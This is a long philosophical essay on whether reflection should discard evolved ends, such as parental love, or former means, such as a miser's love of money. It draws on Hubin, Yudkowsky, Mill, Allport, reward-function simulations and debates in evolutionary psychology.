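# Evolved ends and former means: which human values should reflection filter out?

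## Two ways a value can be "for" something

People value some things as ends, for their own sake, and other things as means, for what they bring about. Someone who takes a bitter medicine to get well values health as an end and the medicine as a means. Many things that people now want for their own sake once served some further purpose. Someone reflecting on their values may learn that one of them has such a history and wonder whether this counts against it. The answer may depend on what kind of purpose the value served and whether any person ever had that purpose.

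Parents want their children to live and do well, and most of them would find it strange if someone asked what they wanted that for. Biologists can still explain why this love exists. Ancestors who cared for their young left more surviving descendants than those who neglected them, so the genetic variants that disposed them to care became common. A miser, on the other hand, might start out at twenty-five wanting money for a house and an easier old age. By seventy he has more than he could spend, buys almost nothing, and still wants more.

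The miser's love of money and the parent's love of a child could both be called "instrumental in origin", but in different senses. The miser first wanted money because he believed it would buy comforts he wanted, and he kept wanting it after that reason was gone. Parental love served reproduction without anyone planning it, much as a bear's thick fur keeps it warm without the bear having chosen it. No ancestor needed to want their genes to spread and love their children as a means to that end.

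The parent's love is an evolved end, which is a desire for something for its own sake that exists because it served fitness and that its holder never held as a means. Fitness here is how well a genetic variant spreads through the reproduction of its carriers and their relatives. The miser's love of money is a former means, because he once wanted money only for what it would lead to and now wants it for its own sake.

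People do confuse the two. The LessWrong wiki has an entry on *Subgoal Stomp*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the replacement of a goal by one of its own subgoals. One of its examples is a person who seeks riches for the sake of a better life and becomes a workaholic who cares only about money. Another is the human species, whose desires for survival, status and so on "served" the implicit goal of genetic fitness. The entry does add that evolution is not an agent. That qualification deserves more weight than it gets, because if no agent ever held the larger goal, nobody lost sight of it. Even if we conclude that the workaholic has forgotten what money was for, we don't yet have a reason to think anything similar about parents.

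### Basic and derived desires

Both the parent and the miser now want something for its own sake, in a sense that depends on what motivates the desire now and not on how it arose. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, calls a desire basic if no other desire, combined with beliefs, motivates it. A derived desire is motivated by another desire and a belief about means. For example, the desire for a drink of water is normally basic, while the desire to turn on the tap is derived from the desire for a drink and the belief that turning on the tap is a way to get one.

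Hubin then alters the example so that a woman has come to associate turning on taps with the pleasure of a cool drink so often that she now simply wants to turn on taps. Her desire has become basic, even though it has an obvious cause in her past. Whether it is basic depends on "some current relation between this desire and the agent's other beliefs and desires".

This definition suggests a rough test, which is to correct the person's belief about what the thing leads to and see whether the desire lapses. In Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone pockets the car keys in order to drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate, then takes them out again after hearing on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The desire to carry the keys disappears along with the belief that they would lead to chocolate. Hubin's tap-turner, however, would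 still want to turn the tap after learning that the water company had cut off the supply. The miser already knows that he will never spend the money, and he wants it anyway. And a parent who learns that a child can never have children does not stop loving the child, which is what one would expect if the love never rested on a belief about descendants.

The test needs some care, because a desire can lose out to a stronger one without lapsing. Yudkowsky imagines a brother who could save his sister with penicillin, except that saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would withhold the penicillin and grieve. His desire that she live is still there, and still basic, but something else matters more to him. Other desires are mixed. If a woman runs both for her health and because she likes running, her desire to run will weaken somewhat if she learns that it does nothing for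 her health. Habit can also keep someone pursuing something for a while after the reason has gone. So the test gives evidence about how a desire is now connected to the rest of a person's mind, and one trial may not be enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives an account close to Hubin's, but a small difference in wording matters. For example, a desire for an espresso, plus the belief that the best espresso is at the bar on Main Street, causes a desire to go to that bar. Some desires must be basic, because if every desire arose this way, the chain of desires would be circular or infinite. The entry classes a desire as instrumental if such reasoning has "produced or sustained" it. Read literally, "produced" would make the miser's love of money instrumental for life, because reasoning produced it when he was twenty-five. Nothing that began as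 a means could ever become an end, so there would be no former means to argue about. Hubin's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how a desire began.

### Proximate and ultimate explanations

Biologists distinguish between how an animal's behaviour works and why it exists. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, call the first kind of explanation proximate and the second ultimate. The two are complementary, and a full account needs both.

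Al-Shawaf (2024), in *Levels of Analysis and Explanatory Progress in Psychology*, illustrates the point with birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. The foster mother exhausts herself feeding an unrelated chick that sometimes kills her own young. The proximate explanation is that she responds to cues such as how loudly a chick begs and how brightly coloured its open mouth is. The ultimate explanation is that these cues normally came from a bird's own hungry offspring, so responding to them helped her ancestors reproduce. When she feeds a foster chick, the same mechanism operates without benefiting her genes.

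Parents' love for their children is therefore no less real because it evolved by helping to spread their genes. Spreading genes is the ultimate explanation of that love, not a rival account of what parents want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that natural selection might well give an animal a basic desire for its offspring's welfare. Such a parent would be a psychological altruist, since it wants its offspring to do well for their own sake. It would typically not be a biological altruist, because that requires behaviour that lowers the animal's own fitness while raising another's.

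The terms are easy to confuse. Philosophers often say "ultimate desire" where Hubin says "basic desire". In that usage, a parent's love is an ultimate desire that also has an ultimate cause, but the two senses of "ultimate" are almost unrelated.

Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that biologists' pairing of "proximate" and "ultimate" has come to conflate two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and one between mechanism and adaptive function. He recommends giving up "ultimate cause" as ambiguous. The standard scheme, which Al-Shawaf sets out, illustrates the ambiguity. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, held that a complete explanation of a behaviour must cover its function, its evolution over time, its development within a lifetime and its present mechanism. Biologists commonly call both function and evolutionary history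 "ultimate", and both development and mechanism "proximate".

The miser fits this scheme awkwardly. His history covers forty-five years and includes a purpose, the comforts he once meant to buy. But it all falls within one lifetime, so the scheme classes it as proximate. Someone who says that parental love is "ultimately" for reproduction and that the miser's money was "ultimately" for comfort is using the word in two senses. The first refers to the differential survival of ancestors, and the second to a man's former intention.

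Gardner, in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design* (2013), would keep the term rather than drop it, but only for adaptive function. He criticizes *More on how and why* (Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, 2013), which he reads as counting anything that operated in a species' evolutionary past as an ultimate cause. That would include random drift, which is chance changes in how common a genetic variant is. Scholl and Pigliucci doubt that Ernst Mayr, whose 1961 article made the distinction famous, meant to contrast past causes with present ones.

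Gardner's point about drift is the useful one for studying values, however the term "ultimate cause" is used. A disposition to value something could be inherited and widespread through luck, in which case it would have an evolutionary history but no function. "Evolutionary function" is therefore a safer term than "ultimate cause". It means the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait, whether or not anyone ever aimed at that effect.

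### Two questions and four kinds of value

We can classify any basic desire by asking whether natural selection favoured it for its effect on fitness and whether the person who has it ever held it as a means. Neither answer determines the other, so there are four possibilities.

| | This person never held it as a means | This person once held it as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection favoured it for its effect on fitness** | A parent's love for a child (an evolved end) | A desire for colleagues' respect, first sought for a promotion and now wanted for itself |
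| **Selection did not favour it** | A fondness for a tune that happened to be playing in a childhood home | The miser's love of money (a former means) |

The desire for respect is a former means that also has an evolutionary function, at least if selection favoured a desire for social standing, as many evolutionary psychologists suppose. But perhaps the newcomer wanted respect for itself from the first day, and the promotion was only the reason she gave. She may not be able to tell from memory. Yudkowsky remarks in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people probably don't store the whole history of how their values arose, and have to reconstruct it by asking what they would want in imagined cases.

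The question about selection has to be whether selection favoured wanting this sort of thing. Every human desire depends on some evolved machinery, including the machinery for learning from reward, which even sea slugs have. If that were enough for a "yes", the miser's love of money would have an evolutionary function too, the fondness for the tune probably would as well, and the bottom row of the table would be empty.

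The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz draw the distinction differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they classify altruistic desires by both their content and the mechanism that produced them. Suppose someone comes to care about a neighbour's welfare for its own sake, but only because caring has brought rewards. Piccinini and Schulz call this "non-classical" altruism because the learning mechanism evolved to benefit its owner. They reserve "classical" altruism for desires produced by evolutionarily altruistic mechanisms or by neutral ones, with "neutral" covering desires that arose by accident. They still count the person in the example as an altruist, though with a taint of egoism. They claim that a desire's origin affects how to describe it, which is much weaker than claiming that its origin could be a reason to give it up.

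### Filters on values

Acting on the stronger claim requires a reflection filter, which is any procedure that discards some of a person's present values for a stated reason.

Moral philosophers often do something similar. In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that one must first ask which judgments to let into the process, and a Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), makes filtering the initial judgments a separate step. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a filter for desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. It keeps the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

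Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed combining the extrapolated volitions of all humanity into a goal for a very powerful AI, but the idea is easiest to see with one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B, which he would ask for if he knew the facts. Extrapolation here removes only his desire for box A, a derived desire that rested on a false belief.

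In Yudkowsky's next case, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred would reject it if his hatred faded. The filter here relies on what Fred wishes he were like as well as on the facts. Yudkowsky therefore includes an early question in the procedure: "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?"

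A fact about origins could enter at that step. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the idealized people also know themselves perfectly. Presumably they would know which of their values had spread because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, and which had started as somebody's plan. They might still not want to be rid of any. Hubin observes that one can examine the causes, content and consequences of a basic desire, but not the reasons for it, because it has none. Of these, a filter on origins uses only the causes.

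One could filter out evolved ends, on the ground that they exist because they spread genes, which the person doesn't care about doing. This would filter out the parent's love for the child but not the miser's love of money. One could instead filter out former means, on the ground that the miser wanted money only for comforts he no longer seeks, so he no longer has the only reason he ever had for wanting it. That objection doesn't apply to parental love, which never rested on such a reason. Or one could filter out neither, and hold that if anything is wrong with loving money, it must be something about the miser's life now.

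## How natural selection produces ends that nobody adopted as means

Nobody adopted parental love as a means to spreading their genes, yet it serves reproduction so well that one might suspect a purpose behind it. People also want food, sex and their children's welfare as ends in themselves, and hardly anyone cares how many copies of their genes exist. This is puzzling if selection favours whatever spreads genes, because it could have produced people who want to spread their genes and who treat food, sex and even children as means to that end.

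### Many wants instead of one

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) starts from the fact that nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of fitness that took relatives into account, so nobody could have pursued it deliberately. An ancestor could still have wanted a large family, but wanting one wouldn't have helped her judge how much to risk for a sister, or know that fat eaten in autumn would help a child live through the winter.

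She couldn't have found these things out by trial and error either. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, point out that an action's effects on fitness often emerge only over generations, long after the person has had to act. One of their examples is helping a brother. The biologist W. D. Hamilton derived the rule that a disposition to help a relative can spread only if C < rB, where C is the helper's reproductive cost, B is the relative's reproductive benefit, and r is how closely the two are related, which is one half for full siblings. Suppose that helping would cost a woman 3 units and bring her brother 4. Selection would work against helping, since 3 is more than half of 4. But she couldn't observe this, and her family would mislead her by pressing her to help. Selection would favour brothers who press for help whenever half the cost is less than the benefit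 (1.5 < 4), and mothers who press for it whenever the full cost is less than the benefit (3 < 4).

Selection doesn't have this difficulty, because it is just the accumulated result of how millions of individuals with different dispositions fared over thousands of generations. Someone who inherits a disposition that is about right doesn't need to know why it is right.

Reproductive outcomes come too late and too rarely for one person to learn much from them. This is enough for the argument here, which does not depend on Cosmides and Tooby's further conclusion, disputed by others, that a mind with only general-purpose learning mechanisms could not have evolved. *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) describes a model by the economist Arthur Robson in which agents have to learn from experience which foods are most useful. If they valued only descendants, they would have too few observations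 to learn from. Valuing certain nutrients directly makes the problem easier.

An ancestor could, however, tell at once whether something tasted sweet. Where a cue like that reliably went together with reproduction, selection could favour brains that found it rewarding. As Yudkowsky puts it, an apple tastes good, and the animal only has to work out how to get more apples. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the abstract of a talk at Simon Fraser University, presents an inherited desire for food as a way to combine two pieces of information. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for you, but only the individual knows where today's food is.

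Yudkowsky grants that a creature could want only fitness. He argues that it wouldn't need a separate drive to eat, because it could be born knowing that starving would stop it from reproducing. He thinks humans aren't like this because animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason far ahead. When human ancestors began to reason, a fairly small change let them use reasoning to get the rewards they already had. Replacing those rewards with a concept of fitness, plus inborn facts about what promotes it, would have meant rebuilding the whole system at once, and selection doesn't work that way. Yudkowsky doesn't measure which changes are easy for evolution, but his judgment about them does explain why people kept the old ends after they became clever enough to plan for new ones.

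The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Thou Art Godshatter" comes from his nickname for evolution, the "blind idiot god", whose one criterion broke into "a thousand shards of desire". The metaphor is slightly misleading, because there was never a desire for fitness that could break.

### Which rewards selection favours

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a formal version of this idea. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward at each moment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over its lifetime. A reward function, R, determines how much reward each situation gives. The agent doesn't choose R, just as an animal doesn't choose what tastes good to it. If h is the history of a whole life and F(h) is the fitness achieved in that life, then the optimal reward function is

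R* = argmax over R of E[ F(h) | the agent learns from R ]

Here E stands for the average over many lives and over the environments the agent might be born into, and "argmax" picks the R with the highest average. The agent itself pursues reward as it lives and learns, and fitness is used only to compare reward functions, by measuring how much of it the same learner achieves with each one.

One candidate for R gives reward only for fitness itself, for example one unit for each birth. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal reward function can't do worse than this one, because this one is among the candidates. The optimal function might do better, and an example with invented numbers shows how.

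Suppose a forager has twenty seasons of adult life and lives each season mainly on nuts or mainly on leaves. A season on nuts gives her a 30% chance of having a child who survives, and a season on leaves gives her a 20% chance. One forager enjoys the taste of fat, so she eats nuts for all twenty seasons and can expect 20 × 0.3 = 6 surviving children. Another forager finds nothing rewarding except surviving children. She tries each food for five seasons and then sticks with whichever gave her more children, tossing a coin to break a tie. Because five seasons are so few, she settles on nuts only about 64% of the time. Now suppose the nuts become harmful, so that a season on them gives only a 10% chance, and neither forager's rewards have changed.

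| Expected surviving children (illustrative) | Nuts are the better food | Nuts have become harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the taste of fat | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Reward for surviving children only | 5.1 | 3.2 |

In the first world, selection favours the love of fat, even though the other forager's reward matches fitness exactly. In the second, the love of fat is a handicap until selection has had time to act.

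Singh and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. Their agent moved around a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners, and the corners used varied from one life to the next. When there was food, every closed box contained some. After opening a box, the agent had one moment to eat before the food escaped, and each meal added one to its fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes.

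In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten. It normally gave a hungry agent −0.05, but only −0.01 while a box was half open, so a hungry agent did better by opening boxes. The agent learned where the boxes were and how to open them before they had ever contained food. An agent with the best reward function based on fitness alone could start learning that opening boxes led to food only once the food arrived. In the other version, which had food from the start, the best reward function gave a hungry agent a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half open.

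The boxes were empty during those first 10,000 steps, so the agent could not have come to like opening them by using them to get food. Opening boxes was therefore an evolved end for the agent rather than a former means. Singh and colleagues call such a reward primary, meaning built in, whereas an animal acquires secondary rewards by learning what predicts the primary ones. They argue that curiosity in real animals is primary too. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring pays off. And exploration stays appealing even when it is no longer paired with food or the like, while a secondary reward loses its appeal unless the pairing is often renewed.

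Opening boxes more often did not always increase fitness. Some reward functions led agents to open them more often than the best one did, but those agents spent less time eating. In another simulation in the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues, drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and a small penalty worked best. If avoiding thirst was rewarded too much, the agent drank when it should have been eating.

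Such rewards help because the agent is limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan while looking for worms. An extra reward for doing things it hadn't done recently helped a lot at intermediate levels of foresight. It didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all or one that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm in that environment. A short life is also a limit, and *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) lists short lifetimes among the conditions in which earlier researchers expected a search for better rewards to help. This agrees with Yudkowsky's concession that a sufficiently knowledgeable creature could do well with fitness as its only end.

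The simulations show that this can happen, but not that human desires arose this way. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through reward functions instead of simulating evolution, and they set the rate at which boxes closed to make moving between them advantageous. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) takes a more biological approach by simulating births and deaths. The rewards in these simulations are also just numbers in a learning algorithm, which are very different from a parent's love.

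Their model also puts everything the agent finds rewarding on a single scale. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that organisms do this. He describes values as "vicarious selectors", or stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. On his account, an organism has many such mechanisms, which work on different problems and timescales, and it never combines their outputs into one measure of value. If so, we should expect a person's evolved ends to conflict, sometimes badly.

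### Executing adaptations

The forager who keeps eating nuts after they have become harmful is still getting the fat she wanted. Yudkowsky makes this point in the title of another essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, a phrase he credits to Tooby and Cosmides. An adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favoured it for some effect. People act on their adaptations whether or not doing so still has that effect. A taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories fifty thousand years ago and now leads them to ice cream. Someone deliberately maximizing fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) states the general principle that when organisms behave adaptively today, and not by chance, it is because past selection shaped them and present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter.

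In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Yudkowsky considers someone who hears that anger evolved because angry ancestors had more children, and who asks whether he is therefore subconsciously trying to have children whenever he gets angry. Yudkowsky answers no. A particular fit of anger has causes in the brain, some of which might be unconscious. The history of ancestors explains why the brain has circuits for anger, but the brain doesn't store that history as a goal. He compares this with a toaster, which contains no intention to make toast. Unlike anger, though, a toaster had a designer who intended it to make toast.

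It makes sense to describe a chess program as trying to win, even though it merely executes instructions, because it scores positions and chooses its moves by the score. If people did something similar for fitness, contraception ought to take away much of the appeal of sex. But as Yudkowsky observes, people have no instinctive revulsion towards condoms.

### A function is not a hidden motive

The motive may be unconscious. Hagen's *Response to Buller* reprints a paper in which the philosopher David Buller accuses evolutionary psychologists of assuming this, and answers it point by point. Buller accepts that none of them believes people unconsciously desire fitness as such, but he says some of them attribute to people unconscious desires for particular components of fitness. For example, the biologists Robin Baker and Mark Bellis reported that women were more likely to have sex outside their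 relationship around ovulation. According to Buller, they interpreted the desire for the lover as the conscious side of an unconscious motive to obtain better genes.

Buller traces the mistake to two meanings of "in order to". If someone goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, a mental representation of getting the ice cream helps cause the trip. When biologists say that a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother into heat, they mean only that killing cubs had this effect in the past and so helped ancestral males reproduce. The lion need not have thought of it. Because the same phrase covers both cases, people can easily combine them and say that a woman wants her lover in order to get good genes in order to reproduce. Her desire then looks like a means to something she has never wanted. Anyone who holds that fitness is the only true end, and everything else a means to it,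 needs an argument that doesn't depend on this ambiguity.

Buller also argues that if people had unconscious motives to reproduce, and human intelligence to serve those motives, they would be better at reproducing. Men would "accidentally" slip out of condoms more often than they do, and women would forget their pills more often. One could reply that the motives are sealed off from general reasoning, but Buller thinks selection would have favoured a mind that could use general reasoning when a specialized mechanism kept failing. Hagen rejects this step because he thinks evolution can't produce general-purpose mechanisms at all. So the argument from failure isn't decisive, but Buller has a simpler explanation, that people want sex, love and the welfare of their children with no further motive.

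On his view, selection favoured the motives themselves. If jealous people kept their partners more often than people who don't mind if their partner is unfaithful, and so left more descendants, then jealousy protected their reproductive interests. They didn't have to want anything beyond what jealous people ordinarily want.

Buller's hardest case is infanticide among the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson had argued that when parents across cultures kill infants, they almost always do so in circumstances where it serves their own fitness, such as when they lack the resources to raise the child. The one clear exception they found involved a Yanomamö taboo that forbade a woman to have sex from when she discovered her pregnancy until she had weaned the child. Some young couples killed their infants so that they could resume having sex sooner. Daly and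 Wilson thought this inconsistent with what evolutionary theory predicts. Buller replies that it seems paradoxical only if one assumes that people want sex as a means to reproduction. If sex is an end in itself that led to reproduction often enough in the past, it isn't surprising that people sometimes pursue it at the expense of their own offspring.

Hagen agrees that inferring motives from functions is a mistake, though he thinks Buller greatly exaggerates how many of his colleagues make it. But he denies that Buller has solved the puzzle about the Yanomamö. Everyone can accept that sexual desire sometimes lowers fitness, but that doesn't explain why it overcame the parents' attachment to their child, when one would expect selection to have made the attachment stronger. This is a fair point, but it leaves Buller's account of sexual desire intact, because Hagen's question is about the relative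 strength of two evolved ends and doesn't imply that either is a means to the other.

Hagen's better criticism is that Buller trusts people's ordinary accounts of their motives too much. A man who is angry that his partner went out might sincerely say that he is angry because she broke a promise to cook dinner, when he is in fact jealous. So people can have motives that they don't recognize. But the unrecognized motive here is jealousy, and Hagen himself calls it nonsensical to say that the man is driven by an unconscious desire to raise his fitness. He treats the case of the lover the same way. The woman wants an attractive man, even if attractive bodies are more symmetrical and symmetry went with good genes among our ancestors. The link with genes helps explain why she finds such men attractive.

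### What a function leaves open

Knowing the function of a value may tell us little about the motive behind it. Fedyk (2014) argues in *How (not) to bring psychology and biology together* that functions and mechanisms almost always stand in a many-to-many relation. Many species can recognize their kin, and biologists commonly think that this ability evolved because it let individuals direct help towards relatives. But western toad tadpoles recognize kin by smell, while acorn woodpeckers rely on the order in which eggs were laid. Conversely, biologists can know the mechanism that gives an insect its warning colours and still disagree about whether the colours spread because they protected the individual or because they protected its relatives.

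Fedyk directs this against psychologists who work out what behaviour would have been useful to our ancestors and then infer an inborn mechanism that produces it. Two of them, Aldo Cimino and Andrew Delton, argued that members of a group would have benefited from trusting newcomers less than veterans, and they predicted an evolved concept of "newcomer". Their experiments seemed to confirm it. But children who start out helpful to everyone, and gradually learn whom to trust and what their group expects, could end up behaving the same way. Fedyk reasons that if two mechanisms lead to the same behaviour, selection can't favour one over the other, so the usefulness of the behaviour is no evidence for either one in particular. In practice, mechanisms may differ in the resources they require or in how well they handle unusual situations, and selection could then favour one of them. But psychologists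 would have to know about those differences before they could draw any conclusion about the mechanism.

This affects how confidently we can call any particular value an evolved end. Cooperative hunting, Fedyk's example, could have spread because it raised the hunters' fitness. People may have been born with an inclination to hunt together, or they may have seen that a few cooperative hunters ate better and copied them. In the second case they took up cooperation as a means, and for any who later came to enjoy it for itself, it would be a former means, even though it had helped their ancestors to reproduce. The evolutionary story could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about the people who hold the value, such as how early in life it appears, whether it depends on experience of what it brings, or, in the case of parental love, how parents grieve for children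 of different ages.

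## How something wanted as a means comes to be wanted for itself

A man who joins a hunt because it brings home more meat may find, years later, that he would go even if he had plenty of meat. It isn't obvious how this happens, since his belief that hunting leads to meat gave him a reason to want to hunt only for the meat. Perhaps the pleasure of eating spread to the hunt by association. Perhaps hunting became an interest that no longer depends on the meat. Or perhaps he needed something to devote himself to, and chose hunting. All three could be true of the same man, but they lead to different predictions about which means become ends and how long the change lasts.

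### Association

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Yet he admitted that people want money, power, fame and virtue for their own sake. This threatened his theory, so he had to explain the love of money.

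Mill says that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people want it for what it buys. Because it helps them get many things they enjoy, they come to associate having it with enjoyment. Eventually they are happy to have money and unhappy to lack it, whether or not they plan to buy anything. Mill observes that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while a person's desires for other things fade.

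Mill tells much the same story about power and fame, although he thinks these also bring some immediate pleasure of their own. He thinks virtue, too, began as a way to get pleasure and especially to avoid pain, as when a child tells the truth to escape a scolding. He is glad that such things become ends, because life would be poor without them and acquired pleasures can last longer and fill more of a life than the primitive ones. But loving money, power or fame can make a person harmful to others, so he approves of it only up to the point where it does more harm than good. He wants people to love virtue as much as possible. Mill therefore judges former means by their effects rather than by their origin.

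To reconcile all this with his theory, Mill says that the miser wants money as "part of happiness". G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), calls this "contemptible nonsense". If happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, coins can't be part of it. Moore accuses Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends, which Mill's whole theory needs. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian himself, was more forgiving and took "part of happiness" as a loose way of saying "source of happiness", a phrase Mill uses in the same passage. On this reading, Mill means only that the miser gets pleasure from knowing he has the money, without any thought of spending it.

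Sidgwick's reading makes Mill consistent, but it may also turn the miser's money back into a means. If the miser ultimately wants the pleasure of knowing that he is rich, he wants the money for the sake of that pleasure. If he wants the money for itself, then people want something besides pleasure as an end, which Mill denied. Mill could avoid the problem by letting "happiness" cover whatever a person wants for its own sake, but then the claim that people ultimately want only happiness would be trivial.

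Mill would probably refuse to choose, because he thought desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant were the same psychological fact. But suppose someone offered to pay the miser a small sum to replace his gold with painted lead and make him forget the exchange. He would enjoy counting the lead just as much, but he would surely turn the offer down. If so, he wants the gold and not only the pleasure. Moore was right that Mill's doctrine had shifted, but the claim that association can turn a means into an end doesn't depend on that doctrine, so a non-hedonist can accept it.

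Psychologists now study something close to Mill's process, which they call conditioned reinforcement. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes the usual experiment. Researchers repeatedly show a rat a light just before they feed it. Later they give it a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and the rat presses the lever again and again. In one experiment, rats kept pressing even after researchers had made that food repellent to them, which suggests that they were not pressing in the hope of getting it.

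A common model of this kind of learning is

new V = V + α(R − V)

where V is the value of the light to the rat, R is the value of the food that follows, and α is the speed of learning. If the food is worth 10 and α is 0.2, the value of the light rises from 0 to 2 after one pairing, to 3.6 after two, and to about 8.9 after ten. If the food then stops coming, R is 0, and the value of the light falls by a fifth each time. After ten more trials it is below 1.

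Rats do lose interest in the light, as animals do in other secondary rewards. This is a problem for Mill, because the miser, who has handled money for decades while buying almost nothing, should likewise have lost interest in it long ago. Rigoli mentions some possible explanations. Responses that have died away in one place can return in another, or after some time, though nobody has systematically studied whether this holds for conditioned reinforcement. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed that money is especially rewarding because people have learned to associate it with many different rewards, which is close to Mill's view, but experiments have given this only modest support. Association therefore explains how a means becomes attractive better than it explains why some people still want it long after it has stopped leading to anything else.

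### Motives that outlast their purpose

The psychologist Gordon Allport discussed this persistence in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He disagreed with Sigmund Freud and William McDougall, who traced adult motives back to a small number of instincts. McDougall, for example, attributed a bric-a-brac collector's enthusiasm to the parental instinct. Allport thought that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed. The connection that remains is "historical, not functional". He called this functional autonomy and concluded that psychologists should study motives as they are now. This fits with Hubin's way of deciding whether a desire is basic.

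Most of Allport's examples come from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and longs for the sea more than ever. A student picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. Allport also applies the principle to phobias and to a prisoner who comes to love his shackles, so he doesn't think an autonomous motive must be good.

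If Allport is right, even a parent's love can be a former means. Another of his examples is a mother who didn't want her child. At first she looks after it because she fears the neighbours' criticism or hopes it will support her in old age, but through caring for it she comes to love it. Years later she stands by her son, even though he is a disgrace who drains her resources and the neighbours criticize her for indulging him.

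But the old motives may have played a smaller part than he supposes. Selection may have favoured parents who grow attached to a baby after feeding and holding it for long enough. The mother's fear of gossip would then have kept her close to the baby until she grew attached, without turning into love. Her love would still be a former means, but like the desire for colleagues' respect it would also have an evolutionary function. We can't tell just from the order in which her motives appeared whether one grew out of the other.

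Allport supports his everyday cases with experiments on animals. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept it up when they were full. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal went on using it for a time even after learning a short, easy one. In another experiment, a researcher twice put collodion, a sticky liquid, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears much more than other rats, although a microscope showed no irritation.

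These results show that behaviour can outlast its purpose, but a habit is not necessarily a desire. Someone who has moved house may absent-mindedly drive to the old address without wanting to be there. Mill also noticed that people often keep doing things out of habit when they no longer desire them. The banker's longing for the sea is better evidence of a desire than the rats' behaviour, because he misses something he has stopped doing.

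McDougall objected that if a means could acquire a driving force of its own through practice, the most practised skills should have the greatest force. Yet hardly anyone feels driven to get dressed. People get dressed to go out or keep warm. Allport conceded the point and revised his principle so that only a skill someone is still perfecting has a driving force of its own. A child who is learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to master the car, but once these skills become automatic, people use them only for other purposes. Scholarship and craftsmanship remain interesting for life because nobody ever finishes perfecting them.

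The revised principle, Allport's answer to McDougall, works for the miser, who can always get more money. But it seems to leave some of Allport's best examples unexplained. The banker doesn't seem to be trying to complete anything by going back to sea, and it would be odd to say that the mother loves her son because he is unfinished.

Another possibility is that Allport overlooked a purpose that remains. He describes a musician who mastered his instrument because a rebuke had stung him, and who now loves it although he is safe from such taunts. McDougall could say that the musician is still asserting himself. The banker may have gone to sea for the wages but also enjoyed the company, and perhaps it is the company he misses. Behaviourists proposed instead that present surroundings trigger the old behaviour. An angler who has usually fished in fine weather might feel like fishing whenever the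 weather is fine, without knowing why. Allport thought this explanation made behaviour depend too much on chance, since people with an interest look for opportunities to pursue it.

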